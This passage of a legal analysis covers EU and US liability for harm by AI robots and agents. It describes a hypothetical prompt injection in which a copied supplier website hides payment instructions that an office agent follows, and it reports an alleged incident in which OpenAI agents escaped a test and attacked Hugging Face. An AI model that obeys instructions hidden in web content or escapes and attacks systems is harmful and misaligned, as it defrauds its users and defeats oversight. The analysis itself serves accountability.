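The directive also treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification, so a robot sold in November 2026 could arguably come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it in 2028.

### Evidence and presumptions

Manufacturers know far more than claimants about how their products work, so the directive gives claimants two kinds of help in proving their case.

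A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The defendant may have to compile new documents from material it already has, though it does not seem to have to run new tests on the robot.

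The court must also presume that a product is defective, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption, in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

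Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage. The presumption that matters most for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes proof difficult.

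A gap in machinery law weakens the second presumption in product liability law. Machinery law contains few specific requirements for the workshop robot's planning model, so a claimant can point to few specific breaches.

### Safety logs and other records

Machinery law gives only the authorities access to the log of a robot's safety decisions. But under the liability directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose any relevant evidence it holds, and the directive does not exempt safety logs.

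| Evidence | Must the maker keep it? | Use to someone the robot has burned |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of software-based safety systems | Yes, for one year | Shows whether the scanner worked |
| Versions of safety software | Yes, for five years | Shows whether an update changed the scanner |
| Risk assessment and test results | Yes, in the technical file, for at least ten years | Shows whether the maker considered solvent near heat |
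| Camera images, commands and plans of the planning model | No | Shows why the robot chose the shelf |

The maker is not required to keep the most useful evidence. One of the robot's logs may also be deleted before a claimant sues, because the deadline is three years after the claimant learns of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Someone burned by the robot should therefore ask the maker within weeks to preserve the data. If the robot lacks a logging function that the law requires, the court presumes a defect.

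A maker would be unwise to record nothing about the planning model so that it has nothing to disclose. A claimant without records can more easily show excessive difficulty, and the maker would have little evidence to rebut the presumption that follows.

### The defences

A manufacturer is normally not liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, updates or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer that can send updates to the workshop robot still has that control, so it remains liable if version 5 of the model is worse than version 1.

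The development risk defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so the defence does not help a maker that failed to read the research. Published experiments show that models controlling robots overlook poisons and fire hazards. The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered this particular mistake with this jar. A court should reject that argument if the underlying defect is unreliable recognition of dangerous substances, which the maker could have found by testing.

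Contracts cannot limit the liability owed to an injured person, and national law cannot cap it. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### The workshop robot burns a visitor

Suppose the robot reaches the market in March 2027. In September the joiner tells it to clear the bench, and it puts an open tin of solvent on the shelf above the heater. The fire burns a visitor, who loses 6,000 euros in wages and a coat worth 150 euros. The claim against the maker has these elements:

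1. **Product.** The robot is a product, and its model is a component wherever it runs. It reached the market after the new rules started.
2. **Damage.** The burns, the lost wages and the coat all count. National law decides whether the visitor also receives money for pain. The joinery's burnt benches do not count, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.
3. **Defect.** Clearing a bench is a foreseeable use, and workshops often contain solvent. The visitor can argue that the public may expect a workshop robot to keep flammable liquids away from heat. The visitor can also point to the machinery rule that errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If the court finds a breach, it presumes the defect.
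4. **Causation.** Fire is a typical result of putting solvent near heat, so the court should presume the link once the visitor has established the defect.
5. **Defences.** The maker controls the software, so it gains nothing by showing that the fault arrived in an update. It could blame the joiner for leaving the tin open, but another person's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the visitor.

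The visitor would probably win. If the fire had burned the joiner instead, the court could reduce the compensation because the joiner's own carelessness contributed to the fire. The maker can try to recover part of its payment from the joinery under national law.

### The office agent pays a fraudster

Suppose a fraudster copies a packaging supplier's website and hides instructions in it for AI agents to use a different bank account. The office agent follows them and pays four invoices of 490 euros, each below the bank's cap of 500 euros. The firm loses 1,960 euros.

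The firm can show that the agent is a product. It also has a good argument that the agent is defective, since people may expect software with access to a payment account to ignore payment instructions hidden in a web page. Security weaknesses can make a product defective, and the fraudster's part in the loss would not reduce the start-up's liability.

The firm's claim still fails because the directive does not cover its loss. The directive compensates only natural persons, which excludes the firm. It also does not compensate pure financial loss, so a retired person whose home assistant sent the same 1,960 euros to the fraudster would have no claim either.

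The directive does cover the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. If the fraudster's website had made a home assistant delete the retired person's family photographs, the directive would cover the cost of recovering them, but it would not cover the cost of recovering the firm's customer files. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, so the directive excludes much of the harm an agent could do when it ranks job applicants.

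The firm can still sue under its contract or under national negligence law. But a subscription contract may limit the start-up's liability to a few months' fees, and in a negligence claim the firm generally has to prove that the start-up was careless.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made the second route easier. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those by companies, for any kind of loss that national law compensates. In some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The firm would still have had to prove the start-up's fault, so the directive would have only partly closed the gap. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

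### When the same request leads to different actions

Suppose an expert repeats the visitor's case 100 times with an identical robot, and the robot puts the tin above the heater three times. The tin clearly caused the fire, but it is harder to say whether a defect caused the robot to put it there, because even a reasonably safe robot might do so occasionally.

If the expert knows only the error rates, the chance that the excess risk caused this accident is:

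P = (p − s) / p

Here p is this robot's error rate and s is the error rate of a robot as safe as the public may expect. Suppose s is 1 in 100.

| This robot's error rate | Chance that the excess risk caused the accident |
|---|---|
| 1.5 in 100 | 33% |
| 3 in 100 | 67% |
| 20 in 100 | 95% |

Courts in many EU countries normally require a high degree of probability, so a claimant relying on the 67% figure could lose. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove should help, because the claimant then needs to show only that the causal link is likely.

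Claimants have a better argument that avoids the calculation. A glass bottle that explodes is defective even if only one in a million does so, and a court could likewise treat a plan that puts solvent above a heater as defective. On this view s is zero, because the public does not have to accept any such plan. Makers will reply that no system that interprets spoken requests can be perfect. How much the directive helps people injured by agents depends largely on which view the courts adopt.

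Proof that one product is defective could help later claimants, because a court may also find other products from the same production series defective. Robots that run the same version of a model seem to form such a series, though a maker that releases a new version every month will dispute which versions belong to it.

### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview. Twelve more had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

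Delays in implementing the directive matter because a directive cannot normally impose duties on a private company until national law implements it. Courts in a state that has missed the deadline must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a visitor burned there could face a longer dispute over which rules apply.

States generally cannot make the directive's rules stricter or weaker, but some differences will remain. Finland excludes the development risk defence, so a robot maker could not use it there. Germany keeps the defence except for genetic engineering products. The Finnish and Swedish proposals also use less demanding language for the "excessive difficulties" that lead to a presumption. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this wording.

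### American tests for a defective design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and most states judge design defects by one or both of the tests that Florida uses. The consumer expectations test resembles the EU definition of a defect. The risk-utility test weighs a design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing the design with a reasonable alternative.

Suppose a control that stops the gripper from opening near a heater costs 60 euros per robot. It reduces the chance of a serious fire over the robot's life from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, and an average fire causes 200,000 euros of harm. The control then prevents 200,000 × (0.0005 − 0.00005) = 90 euros of expected harm per robot. This is more than the control costs, so leaving it out counts against the maker.

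The EU definition of a defect does not require claimants to propose an alternative design. California also eases their burden, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

American courts have also had to decide whether an AI application is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after the suicide of her teenage son, who had used it. The company argued that the app was a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida held that it was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations.

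The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology. The judge ruled before trial and assumed the mother's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the case as a sign that courts are extending an approach based on function and design from social media to AI systems. That approach should suit agents, because when the workshop robot moves a tin or the office agent sends a payment, the harm comes from an action and is hard to attribute to an idea. The office agent's customer would still face an obstacle, because American courts also generally exclude purely financial loss from product liability claims.

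### California's case against OpenAI

In the most prominent case about AI agents, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition law and public nuisance (a claim against conduct that endangers the community), not on product liability.

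California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports the reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

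Product liability would have been a poor fit because OpenAI was testing experimental models it had not sold, and the victim was a company. The EU directive would fail for the same reasons, since a manufacturer is not liable for a product it neither placed on the market nor put into service. Public nuisance also allows the state to act before a particular person has been injured. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. These remedies would do more to prevent another attack than compensating Hugging Face would.

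Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT combines claims of strict liability, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over safety claims and harm to children. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

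### Whether liability is enough

The main argument for relying on liability is that it makes the company that can best prevent accidents pay for them, without requiring a regulator to predict every task. A maker that must pay for solvent fires has a reason to look for dangers that no standard mentions. US senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, arguing that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

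Some critics fear that liability will discourage useful products. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), raises the possibility that claimants' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but also that such lawsuits may eventually fail. The EU directive limits this danger by requiring a defect and excluding financial losses, but the exclusion also removes much of the incentive to make the office agent safer.

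A stronger objection is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up has 5 million euros and its agent has a 1% chance of causing 1 billion euros of harm. The expected harm is 10 million euros, so a safeguard that costs 1 million and removes the risk is worth buying. But the start-up can lose only its 5 million, so its expected loss is 50,000 euros, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

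AI companies can become insolvent. Character.AI, the company behind the app in the Florida case, has declared bankruptcy (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. Such a scheme helps victims, but it makes companies more careful only if riskier companies pay more into it.

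Some harms are also too large for any company to compensate, and some cannot be repaired with money. If agents disabled a region's electricity supply in winter, people would die before anyone filed a claim, and the losses could exceed the assets of the largest AI company. Liability protects least against accidents like these, so they are where rules that apply before release matter most.

Compulsory insurance could reduce the judgment-proof problem for smaller accidents, because the start-up would pay a premium that reflected the risk. The directive does not require insurance, but the Commission must examine its availability when it evaluates the rules, by December 2030 at the latest. An insurer would first need to estimate how often the agent causes harm in tasks that nobody has listed, which the maker cannot do in its risk assessment. But the insurer can raise the premium after a year of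 claims, whereas the maker has to finish its assessment before the first sale.
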